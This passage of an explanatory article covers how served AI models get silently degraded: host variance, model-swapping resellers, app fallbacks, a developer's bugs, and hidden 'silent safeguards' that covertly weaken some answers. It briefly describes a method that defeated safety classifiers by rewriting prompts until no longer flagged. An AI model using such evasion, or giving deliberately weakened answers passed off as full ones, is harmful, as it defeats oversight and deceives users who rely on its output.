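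The method compares an endpoint only with its own past, which is its biggest gap. If a host has run a model at four bits since first offering it, the readings will stay steady, just as weighing a coin every day won't reveal that it was clipped before the first weighing.

Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered on the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 when customers used it through OpenRouter, which makes each check there more expensive.

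### The same model at different hosts

Leshin and colleagues compared hosts with one another and with their own past behavior. Every few hours, their Stability Monitor sends an endpoint 800 short requests based on a fixed set of prompts. It converts the answers into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and uses these as the endpoint's fingerprint. When there is strong enough evidence that new fingerprints differ from the first, the monitor records a change and uses the latest fingerprint as its new baseline. In trials on the researchers' own machines, it detected a switch from 16 to 8 bits at the next fingerprint, but needed 18 fingerprints to detect a slight change in the randomness of the answers.

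In November 2025 the researchers monitored one version of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, at several hosts. Moonshot's own endpoint stayed stable, while at DeepInfra nearly every new fingerprint counted as a change. Over two days at the end of the month, each host's fingerprints resembled one another more than those of other hosts, so the researchers could identify the host from its answers alone. Customers who requested the same model by name were getting recognisably different versions of it from different hosts.

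When the monitor flagged the host Parasail in December, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers. DeepInfra's constant changes have no such explanation. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that a host could look unstable all the time without altering the model if it spreads requests over several kinds of machine.

Moonshot ran its own comparison in the same month, and DeepInfra did very well in it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and examines how the model calls software tools. One measure is how closely the host's model agrees with Moonshot's about when to call a tool. Moonshot's own service scores only about 84% against itself, because the answers are partly random, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The other measure is the share of calls that are in the form the tool requires. These are some of the results of 15 November 2025 for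 the version that Leshin and colleagues were watching:

| Where the model ran | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | (reference) | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | above 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| Chutes | above 80% | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| vLLM, free serving software | above 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | above 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
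| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

The least stable host in one study therefore made no formal errors in the other. Valid tool calls are only one part of quality, but this result is a good reason not to assume that instability means decline. Nebius is more worrying because its version called tools about half as often as Moonshot's. An agent that fails to look something up may give a wrong answer without any error message.

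Moonshot has an interest in these results because it also sells access to Kimi. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), which introduced the test, recommends Moonshot's own API. But several competitors got perfect marks for valid calls, and Moonshot published the test software and half of the questions, so a host that disputes its score can repeat the test.

### How a host can lose quality by accident

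Together's customers lost more than a quarter of their tool calls, which is a material loss, but it doesn't show that Together had clipped the model. Together and three other hosts scored between 71.9% and 72.9%, close to the 76.0% and 73.1% that Moonshot measured for vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that hosts use to run models. These hosts may simply have been running the standard software.

An engineer traced the standard software's poor results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. In the first attempt, Kimi K2 on vLLM made 218 valid tool calls, where Moonshot's service made almost 1,300. The engineer found three faults:

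- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its answer, so the model often just continued the user's text.
- When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM inserted a stray piece of computer code in its place.
- vLLM discarded tool calls whose labels deviated slightly from Moonshot's format.

Moonshot fixed the first two faults by changing the template it publishes with the model, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. None of the faults involved precision or the weights.

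In most of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that the customer hadn't offered it, the same mistake that quantisation made more common in Google's Gemma-4-31B. Moonshot's own service runs an additional program that stops the model from writing the name of any tool the customer hadn't offered. vLLM had no such program, so a host could run Moonshot's exact weights at full precision and still get about a quarter of the calls wrong.

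A customer who chose Kimi K2 for its published reliability got less reliable results from such a host, and if nobody mentioned the difference, this was a silent downgrade. But Moonshot, the model's maker, shares the responsibility, because hosts didn't have the software that the published weights needed to reach the quality Moonshot had attached its name to. Moonshot now advises hosts to add a similar safeguard.

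Customers cause some bad scores themselves. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the complaints about Kimi K2 Thinking to incorrect token-sampling settings. Moonshot then locked those settings in its own API. It still found widespread differences between its service and other hosts', and replaced the tool-calling test with a broader set that includes long mathematics problems, because short tests can miss damage from quantisation and cache faults. The full set takes about 15 hours on 16 graphics chips, which is more computing time than most customers would use to check a host.

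Hosts also differ in ways that have little to do with how well the model answers. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests to open models through AI Ping, a measurement and routing service run by their employer. Listed prices clustered near the makers' own, but speed, context limits and error handling varied a good deal. A lower context limit can itself be a downgrade. The researchers found that customers could save 37.8% on one model by switching between hosts, but they did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good, so it is unclear whether the saving would come with worse answers.

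### Why OpenRouter began to sort its hosts

OpenRouter passes on billions of requests a month and can compare hosts in real use. In August 2025 it started checking whether each tool call was in a valid form, named a tool on the customer's list and had arguments that fit the tool. According to *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), the company's announcement of a tier called Exacto, hosts of the same model differed much more on these checks than on ordinary benchmarks. If customers added ":exacto" to the name of one of five models, their requests went only to hosts that had accurate tool calls, a normal frequency of calls and few customers who had blocked them.

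In March 2026 OpenRouter made the sorting automatic for requests that involve tools. It now reassesses hosts about every five minutes and tries the poor ones last. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that in the first days, the share of faulty tool calls fell from about 8% to about 1% for the Chinese models GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. For gpt-oss-120b it fell from 5.6% to 3.5%. Under the earlier rule, which favoured cheap hosts, many customers had been getting worse service than other hosts offered under the same model name.

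This weakens the resemblance to Gresham's law, since a careful host no longer loses agents' requests just because it charges more. The gateway still routes other requests mainly by price unless the customer asks for Exacto. It also compares each host of a model with competing hosts rather than with the maker's original, so if most hosts downgrade it in the same way, none of them will stand out.

Clark says, "We don't believe that any of our providers have ever intentionally compromised model quality." OpenRouter depends on these companies, so it isn't a neutral source, and it kept its full data private at first to give them time to improve. But some of the evidence supports Clark. A week after gpt-oss-120b was released, its benchmark scores differed widely between hosts, and by the next month most of them were close together. Hosts would have reason to fix faulty software that quickly, but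 no reason to reverse so soon a cut in quality they had made to save money.

Oliva likewise attributes most of the variation to the software that reads tool calls, and says OpenRouter has seen no measurable harm to tool calls from quantisation alone. Jang and colleagues did find serious harm in one model, but a gateway that looks at many models together could easily miss such a case. OpenRouter has also noticed that some hosts' versions of a model use 30% more tokens than usual for the same work. Customers pay for every token, but OpenRouter only raises the issue with these hosts and doesn't yet lower their priority.

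The operator of Glama, a smaller gateway, takes a much harsher view. The operator wrote in *Kimi vendor verifier*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, that Glama had removed all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The operator named no host and gave no measurements, so this remains an allegation, but it carries some weight because Glama lost part of its product range by acting on it.

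### Resellers that seem to swap the model

The best evidence that sellers replace one model with another concerns unofficial resellers. These resellers sell access to closed models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the makers don't offer it, and do not document how they obtain it. *Real Money, Fake Models* found the addresses of 17 such resellers in the software behind 187 research papers. Of 92 projects that used a model through an API, all from two 2024 conferences, 21 relied on at least one of these resellers. If a reseller swapped the model, the published results describe a different model from the one named in the paper.

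The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. They used a fingerprinting tool to send set questions to each of the 24 services and find the closest match among known models. The tool reported mismatches at 11 of them. When the researchers tried it on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged those running the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, it would produce about one false alarm if all 24 resellers' services were running the models they advertised.

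Only six of the mismatches were downgrades, in which the match was a weaker model than the customer had ordered. For instance, one reseller charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two resellers seemed to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with the version that doesn't reason. In four other cases the match was a larger or newer model than the one ordered, and in one it was a dated release from the same DeepSeek line. Resellers have little reason to supply better models than customers order, so the tool may sometimes have confused closely related models.

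The GPT-5 sold by two resellers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of the resellers charged the official price. But on competition mathematics these services scored only 2.2 to 7.8 percentage points below the real GPT-5, which a model with nine billion weights could hardly have done. A separate statistical test confirmed that their answers differed from those of the official service. Perhaps the resellers were using a stronger model that the tool couldn't recognize, or sending only some of the requests to GPT-5. The researchers treat a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution but not proof, and they draw no conclusion about intent.

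Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% at Google. Nobody outside knows the cause, though the researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or sharply cut the model's reasoning to save money. The three resellers' results were within a percentage point of each other, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier.

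### Apps accused of switching models

Perplexity, an AI search company, admitted to answering with a model other than the one displayed. Its paying subscribers can choose among models from several makers. From early November 2025, many of them complained that the app was secretly sending requests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking to cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. According to remio's *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, a post on a software company's blog, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied that the app did sometimes use a fallback model when demand was high, when the chosen model returned an error or when heavy use suggested fraud. He said an engineering bug had then made the icon under the answer show the wrong model. Perplexity fixed the icon and promised to experiment with clearer notices.

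This explanation confirms the main complaint, that subscribers had received another model's answers under the name they had chosen. Where those answers were materially worse, this was a silent downgrade. The intent is still disputed. Users remarked that Perplexity's bugs always seemed to save it money, and Haiku cost about a third as much as Sonnet. But an overloaded service needs a fallback, and a faulty label is an ordinary kind of bug. Nobody has published how many answers were affected or how much worse they were. Subscribers have since sued, and Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* lists rerouting to less capable models among their claims.

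A similar accusation against Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, rests on much weaker evidence. In the forum thread *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a user had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the chat on Cursor's documentation pages and asked which model it was. The answer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. A reply on Cursor's behalf denied any switching and pointed out that models often get this question wrong. Another user had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 the same question directly through Anthropic's API, and the answer was also Sonnet 3.5. A model's answer about its identity comes mainly from its training text, much of which is about earlier models. Chat apps often state the right name in the system prompt, but an API request includes it only if the customer adds it.

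An error can also give users a more expensive model than the one they selected. In *UI shows Gemini 3.1 Pro selected, but backend continues to use Opus*, a user of Google's developer forum reported that an app kept using Anthropic's Opus after they switched it to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user noticed because their Opus allowance ran out. Someone who had selected Opus and received a cheaper model would have had no such warning.

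## Downgrading by the model's own maker

Much of what outsiders know about a decline in a closed model comes from the maker's own account. Anthropic has documented three episodes in some detail. In August 2025 it accidentally made its models worse. In spring 2026 it openly lowered one setting and also made two mistakes. In June 2026 it deliberately weakened some answers and hid from users which ones.

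### Three bugs in August 2025

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. The answers were worse as a result. According to Anthropic, this affected about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4. On 29 August, the company made a routine change to how it distributed requests among its servers, and the share rose to a peak of 16% in one hour on 31 August.

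The fault affected users unevenly. The router tended to keep a conversation on the server where it had started, so one user could get bad answers repeatedly while another noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud, fewer than four requests in a million were misrouted.

Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August, both on Google's AI chips. One was a wrong setting, connected with a measure to speed up the servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an answer to a question in English could have a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious errors. This fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine.

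The other fault was in the sampling code. The model calculated its probabilities at 16 bits, but the software that translates the program for the chip carried out some steps at 32 bits. Different parts of the program could then rank different tokens first, and sometimes the best token was dropped. Anthropic patched around this in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the patch, which had been hiding a worse fault. The fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only when the chip was handling certain numbers of requests together. Whether the fault appeared also depended on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

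Anthropic confirmed the sampling fault in its small model Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there too. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, even though the exact one was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. None of these revealed what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its final scores therefore held up, as did those of the quantised Gemma agent that kept calling tools it didn't have. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read customers' conversations, so they often could not look at the bad answers. Each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints contradicted one another. Complaints jumped on 29 August,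 but nobody at first connected this with the routine change made that day.

Nothing in the account suggests that Anthropic meant to save money at its customers' expense, and the account is detailed enough, with code samples, for other engineers to judge whether it makes sense. But two of the three faults came from code meant to make the service faster. A company that honestly promises never to reduce quality because of demand can still reduce it by accident when it tries to meet that demand quickly.

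Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that customers use. The next problems arose mostly elsewhere, in the software between the user and the model.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that it later reversed or repaired.

| Change | In force | Models | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Dialog in the program, entry in the list of updates |
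| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | None reported |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | None reported |

At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and it used up subscribers' allowances. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results in much less time. After users complained, the company added a notice at start-up and a more visible selector. Most people still kept the medium default, although Anthropic had announced it and anyone in Claude Code could change it.

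Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that subscribers on the Pro plan could not change the effort level in the desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. She also reported that many users complained that the company had not drawn attention to the change. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered that the company had notified them with a pop-up. Both can be true, since people who are busy working tend to close pop-ups without reading them.

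In the conversations it affected, the bug did more damage than the lower setting. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that at each turn the model has a record of why it made its earlier changes. Anthropic also caches each recent conversation and discards the cached copy if the user is away for long enough. On 26 March the company tried to make it cheaper to resume a conversation after an hour's break by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

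Because of a programming error, Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept only its most recent block of reasoning, and lost even that if the user sent a message mid-step. As it worked, it had less and less record of why it was doing so, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some subscribers' allowances ran out faster than usual. If so, these customers used more of their allowance on worse answers.

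The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version customers get.

The instruction to write briefly appeared on the same day as Opus 4.7, a wordy model. It limited most final answers to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers found the 3% drop only later, on one test, when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. It affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Nobody outside Anthropic had used Opus 4.7 in Claude Code without this instruction, so its users had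 no better earlier version to compare it with. They could only have noticed that the model fell short of its published results.

### What users measured

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, published the most detailed complaint. Her analysis covered 6,852 session files from Claude Code, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (VentureBeat, 2026). She estimated that the model's reasoning had become much shallower since February. It used to read several files before changing anything, but now it tended to start editing at once, stop early and settle for the simplest fix.

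Cherny thanked her for her careful work but disputed the main conclusion. He wrote that the program had begun hiding the model's reasoning from the screen in February, and that this did not affect how much the model reasoned. He named two other changes that probably did matter. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had set the length of its own reasoning for each task, and in early March the default effort setting had dropped to medium.

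His objection weakens the estimate of reasoning depth if that estimate relied on text the program no longer showed. It doesn't affect the rest of the analysis, because the logs record which files the model read before editing even when its reasoning is hidden. Anthropic's later account also fits the dates poorly. Laurenzo saw the decline begin in February, but none of the three changes in that account came before 4 March. The switch to flexible thinking time on 9 February fits better, but Anthropic did not list it among the causes. However, the logs come from ordinary work, not a controlled test, so the tasks may have become harder.

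The deletion bug had been running for a week when Laurenzo wrote. Anthropic fixed it eight days later and described it publicly on 23 April. Until then, the company's public explanations had dealt with settings and displays, though the bug had also affected some of its critics.

A more popular piece of evidence was much weaker. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and from second place to tenth. The software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier result covered six tasks and the later one thirty. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from a single answer that nobody had repeated. Like the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers, the case shows the importance of asking a model the same questions both times.

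### The model and the product

Anthropic stressed in April that the model's weights and the servers running them were the same, that its API worked as before, and that only the products built on top had changed. This distinction is useful to engineers and to some customers. A firm that sent its own requests to the API, with its own instructions and effort setting, still got the service it had paid for.

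The distinction is of little use to someone who chose "Opus 4.6" from the menu in Claude Code. That person bought the model's name along with the setting, the cache and the system prompt, and could not use the weights without them. The API and the product are also not fully separate, because some firms pay for Claude Code through the API. The program's changelog shows that on 7 April Anthropic raised the default effort from medium to high for these customers as well. Until then, the API had delivered the medium effort that Claude Code requested.

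Of the three changes, only the deletion bug was clearly a silent downgrade, and it was an accident. Anthropic deliberately added the instruction to write briefly but did not intend its effect on quality. As an apology, it reset all subscribers' usage limits. It also promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately for each model, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence.

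### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but was available only to vetted partners. Fable has extra safeguards, and Anthropic explained in a footnote to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it gave the models different names because of them. By this reasoning, a buyer should be able to tell from the name what the maker has restricted.

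According to the announcement, if one of Fable's screening classifiers detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic wrote that users "will be informed whenever this occurs" and that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The announcement did not mention a fourth limit, on people trying to build advanced AI models.

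Anthropic described this limit only in the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, preserves the original passage. Fable would keep answering these requests itself, but less effectively, and the company named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees.
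- A steering vector is a set of numbers that the server adds to the model's intermediate results while it works, which pushes its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights, which the company can apply to some requests and leave off for others.

With any of these methods, Fable still answers the user, so a test designed to catch a substituted model might not detect the change. The passage gave the design of training systems and of AI chips as examples of affected work. Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mainly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all the cases, about three in ten of their requests would have got a weakened answer. They were probably heavy users, which would make the share smaller.

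Anthropic wrote that it feared speeding up other developers who might not take comparable precautions, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. It was not trying to save money, but weakening competitors' tools also benefits a company commercially. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research in which it was hindering others.

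Anthropic acted like a king who announces that three in every ten thousand shillings will be short of silver, then gives those shillings the same stamp as the rest.

### The argument over silence

The argument for hiding a limit is that a visible one is easier to get round. People who see a refusal know they have hit the limit, so they can change the wording a little and try again. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute had defeated Anthropic's classifiers this way, with a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, guided only by whether the classifier flags it. If the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer, each attempt takes much longer to judge, and the judging is hard to automate.

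Anthropic later gave a related reason in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). A visible safeguard has to withstand people who probe it, and making it strong enough takes time. A hidden one can target a narrower range of requests, so the company could release Fable quickly and affect few innocent users. This is a serious argument, because a broad filter also does harm by denying the better model to people with harmless questions.

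But the same argument would also justify silence about requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which are more dangerous than requests for help with a training system, and Anthropic handled those openly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this point and finds no good answer. Readers of the essay also disagreed about whether silence would fool a determined opponent. One thought that a foreign laboratory would study the pattern for a few hours and then treat weak answers as refusals. Another doubted it, since someone who had never seen Fable's full ability in this field would have nothing to compare the answers with. If that reply is right, ordinary customers would find the downgrade even harder to detect, because they have less time and skill to investigate.

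The most important objection for buyers is the harm done by errors they can't see. If a university engineer asks why a training run on 200 chips keeps stalling and the model refuses to answer, she can ask another model a minute later, but a plausible, deliberately weakened answer may waste a week of her time. Anthropic expected the limits to have little effect on behaviour beyond their purpose, but such effects are hard to control. It reported in its revised system card that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, though it tracked signs of distress in the model and found no increase in the released version.

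Hidden limits also take away the usual way of correcting a filter, in which people complain about wrong refusals and the company adjusts the classifier. People who get a weak answer without explanation don't know they have anything to report. The essay's author feared that the range of affected requests could then grow without anyone outside the company noticing.

The loss of trust reaches much further than the affected requests, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to 10% of requests anyway, and to 50% of those it deliberately handles less well. For customers as a whole, with 0.03% of requests affected, only about one bad answer in 670 is deliberate. For a researcher whose work lies close to the forbidden field, the limits may apply to 5% of requests. Her bad answers then come from two sources:

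- ordinary mistakes: 95% × 10% = 9.5% of her requests
- deliberate weakening: 5% × 50% = 2.5% of her requests

About a fifth of her bad answers are deliberate, and she can't tell which, so she has reason to distrust the model whenever it gives her a bad answer. Several AI safety researchers told the essay's author that they couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the limits, and hesitated to use Fable at all.

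Anthropic's conduct also conflicted with what it had published. Under its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, passing off a watered-down answer as a full one is a form of dishonesty. It makes no difference to the person reading the answer that the constitution arguably binds the model and not the company, or that the model was not choosing to hold back.

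### From hidden limits to a visible fallback

Anthropic reversed its decision on 10 June, a day after the launch. It apologised and told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". From that week, requests flagged by the classifier would go visibly to Opus 4.8. On 12 June the company suspended Fable because of a US government order on exports, so the hidden limits were in force for at most a few days.

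Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company defended it by citing its terms of service and national security, for instance the need to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Willison, who believed that Anthropic had never before announced a silent intervention of this kind, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to abandon the whole category. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who had protested loudly, found the visible filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He considered the hidden filters the damaging part.

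The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes the new arrangement. In the apps, users learn which model answered. On the API, the server blocks the request and returns a reason, with a category that the customer's software can read. Customers can also choose to have a weaker model answer automatically, and the response then records the switch. The card's list of changes notes that an earlier version described different safeguards, but the card no longer includes the original description, so readers have to find it in copies made by others.

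Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms once the downgrades were visible, because it had built the new classifiers to catch a wide range of requests and would make them more precise later. One reader of the essay soon had a false alarm when he asked Fable to check and repair some doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper, and Opus 4.8 took over. He found its work good and wrote that he would not have known about the switch without the notice. His case gives some support to both sides, because the weaker model served him well, but he could also have been downgraded every day without suspecting it.

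The system card gives a rough measure of how much a fallback can lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a safeguard stepped in and Opus 4.8, which scores 82.7% by itself, finished the work. That share is far above the 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave as an upper limit for ordinary use, so the average is a poor guide for customers who do this kind of programming. A hidden loss of 3.7 points would be material. But Anthropic published Fable's score with its safeguards on, and the fallback comes with a notice, so buyers get what the name led them to expect.

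Later versions have kept the fallback, at least for biology and cybersecurity. By August 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sent it to the newer Opus 5 and said that users see the switch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, includes a section on how falling back affects the model's behaviour. The card's opening summary covers the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but does not mention limits on AI development.

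The false alarms have become rarer. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* cites the company's figure of 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of the drop came from a rule change. Anthropic now allows Fable to look for weaknesses in software and blocks only attempts to exploit them. Customers could see and report the earlier refusals, which they could not have done with weakened answers.

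### OpenAI's promise and its routers

OpenAI's firmest promise is about its API. When it cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80% in June 2025, some customers suspected that it had quantised the model. Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, replied on Hacker News that the weights were the same and that a changed model would get a new name. He made an exception for chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias meant to follow the model in ChatGPT. Monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues found no suspected changes at OpenAI, which gives the promise some limited support.

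OpenAI has always given itself more freedom in ChatGPT. GPT-5, launched in August 2025, was a group of models under one name, with a router that decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model would answer. On launch day the router broke down for several hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that this had made GPT-5 seem much dumber than it was, and promised to show more clearly which model was answering. The downgrade users got during those hours was silent but unintentional, like the one caused by Anthropic's misrouted requests.

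OpenAI began another kind of routing in September 2025. At the start of the month, it had announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. Some subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o then noticed that a different model was answering when they wrote about their feelings. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models for single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

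As with the first version of Fable's limits, the company had published the rule but did not mark the individual cases. Unlike in Fable's case, a suspicious user could ask, and the replacement was in most respects the stronger model, both of which count in OpenAI's favour. Whether it was also a downgrade depends on what the subscriber was paying for. Many had kept GPT-4o for its warm manner, which the replacement lacked. OpenAI's clearest silent downgrade remains the cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026.

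### Promises, and the suspicion about busy hours

The makers' promises differ in ways that are easy to overlook.

| Date | Who made the promise | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An OpenAI employee | Changed weights under a fixed API name | Other parts of the serving configuration, aliases, ChatGPT |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Lower quality because of demand, time of day or server load | Accidents, and cuts made for other reasons |
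| April 2026 | Anthropic | Any intentional degradation of its models | Accidents, and settings in its products |

The hidden limits in Fable did not break Anthropic's promise of September 2025, because they had nothing to do with demand. But they are very hard to reconcile with its broader promise of April 2026, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later, the company released Fable with measures designed to make it less effective. Anthropic could say that it had meant degradation for all users, or that a safeguard does not count as degradation, but customers could not have guessed either exception from the sentence.

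No public evidence shows that makers deliberately run their models at lower precision, or swap in weaker ones, when their servers are busy, but many users suspect it. The suspicion is understandable, because a company that is rationing messages also has a motive to use less computing power on each answer. In spring 2026 Anthropic had several outages, and in late March it tightened the limits on how much its subscribers could use Claude from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. It said openly that it was doing this to manage demand, and expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before.

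Anthropic has repeatedly denied deliberate rationing. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports its statement that the lower effort setting in Claude Code was unrelated to a shortage of computing power or to the coming Mythos model. VentureBeat called the claims about throttling unproven, and that description is still fair. The misrouting of August 2025 could also innocently explain some of what users notice. It made quality vary from hour to hour and got worse after Anthropic changed how it balanced load across its servers, so from outside it could easily have looked like deliberate rationing.

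The denials are hard to check, though. Chauvin and colleagues did not monitor Anthropic's endpoints, and Anthropic itself wrote both accounts of its faults, after weeks of user complaints. A customer could test the suspicion by asking the model the same questions at 8 a.m. and midnight Pacific time every day for several weeks.

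## Testing a served model from outside

A customer who compares a model's answers at 8 a.m. and at midnight needs to ask enough questions to tell a real difference from luck. If the model gets 78% right in the morning and 80% at night, a few hundred questions are too few, because luck can easily produce a gap of that size or hide a real one.

### Why benchmarks are a poor assay

The number of questions depends on the size of the drop, the risk of a false alarm that the customer accepts (usually 5%) and the chance of catching a real drop (usually 80%, which statisticians call the power of the test). With separate questions for each time of day, the calculation is:

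questions per side = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the drop, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many questions. Asking the same questions both times reduces the number needed. If the two versions disagree on one question in ten, roughly 2,000 are enough.

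Well-known benchmarks are often much smaller. The mathematics competition AIME has 30 problems a year, so a model that solves 80% on average can easily score 73% one day and 87% the next. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $10 per million tokens, a single test with 6,500 answers of 1,000 tokens each costs $65, but repeating it every day costs nearly $24,000 a year.

Benchmarks also measure only part of what a model does. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that auditors usually have the model output its most likely token every time, while customers mostly get tokens drawn at random according to their probabilities. A change in those probabilities that leaves the most likely token the same won't affect such a benchmark. Most benchmark questions also have short answers, while many customers want long ones.

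In April 2025 Cai and colleagues tested several ways of telling quantised models from the originals. Benchmark scores were mostly too close to help. Zhu and colleagues cite Cai's findings that a classifier trained to recognise models by their writing also failed on quantised versions, and that asking a model for its name reveals nothing about its size, version or precision. Statistical tests on the text detected some kinds of cheating but not others. Log probabilities gave stronger evidence when the seller provided them.

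### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer who wants to know whether two services run the same model doesn't have to grade any answers. It is enough to show that the answers come from different probabilities. Gao and colleagues turned this idea into a test for open models:

1. The tester chooses 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia articles, and asks for a continuation.
2. The tester collects ten continuations of each prompt from the host and ten from the published weights, running on a trusted machine.
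3. A program compares pairs of continuations of the same prompt, position by position, and counts the matches.
4. It averages the matches between two reference texts, between two host texts, and between a reference text and a host text.
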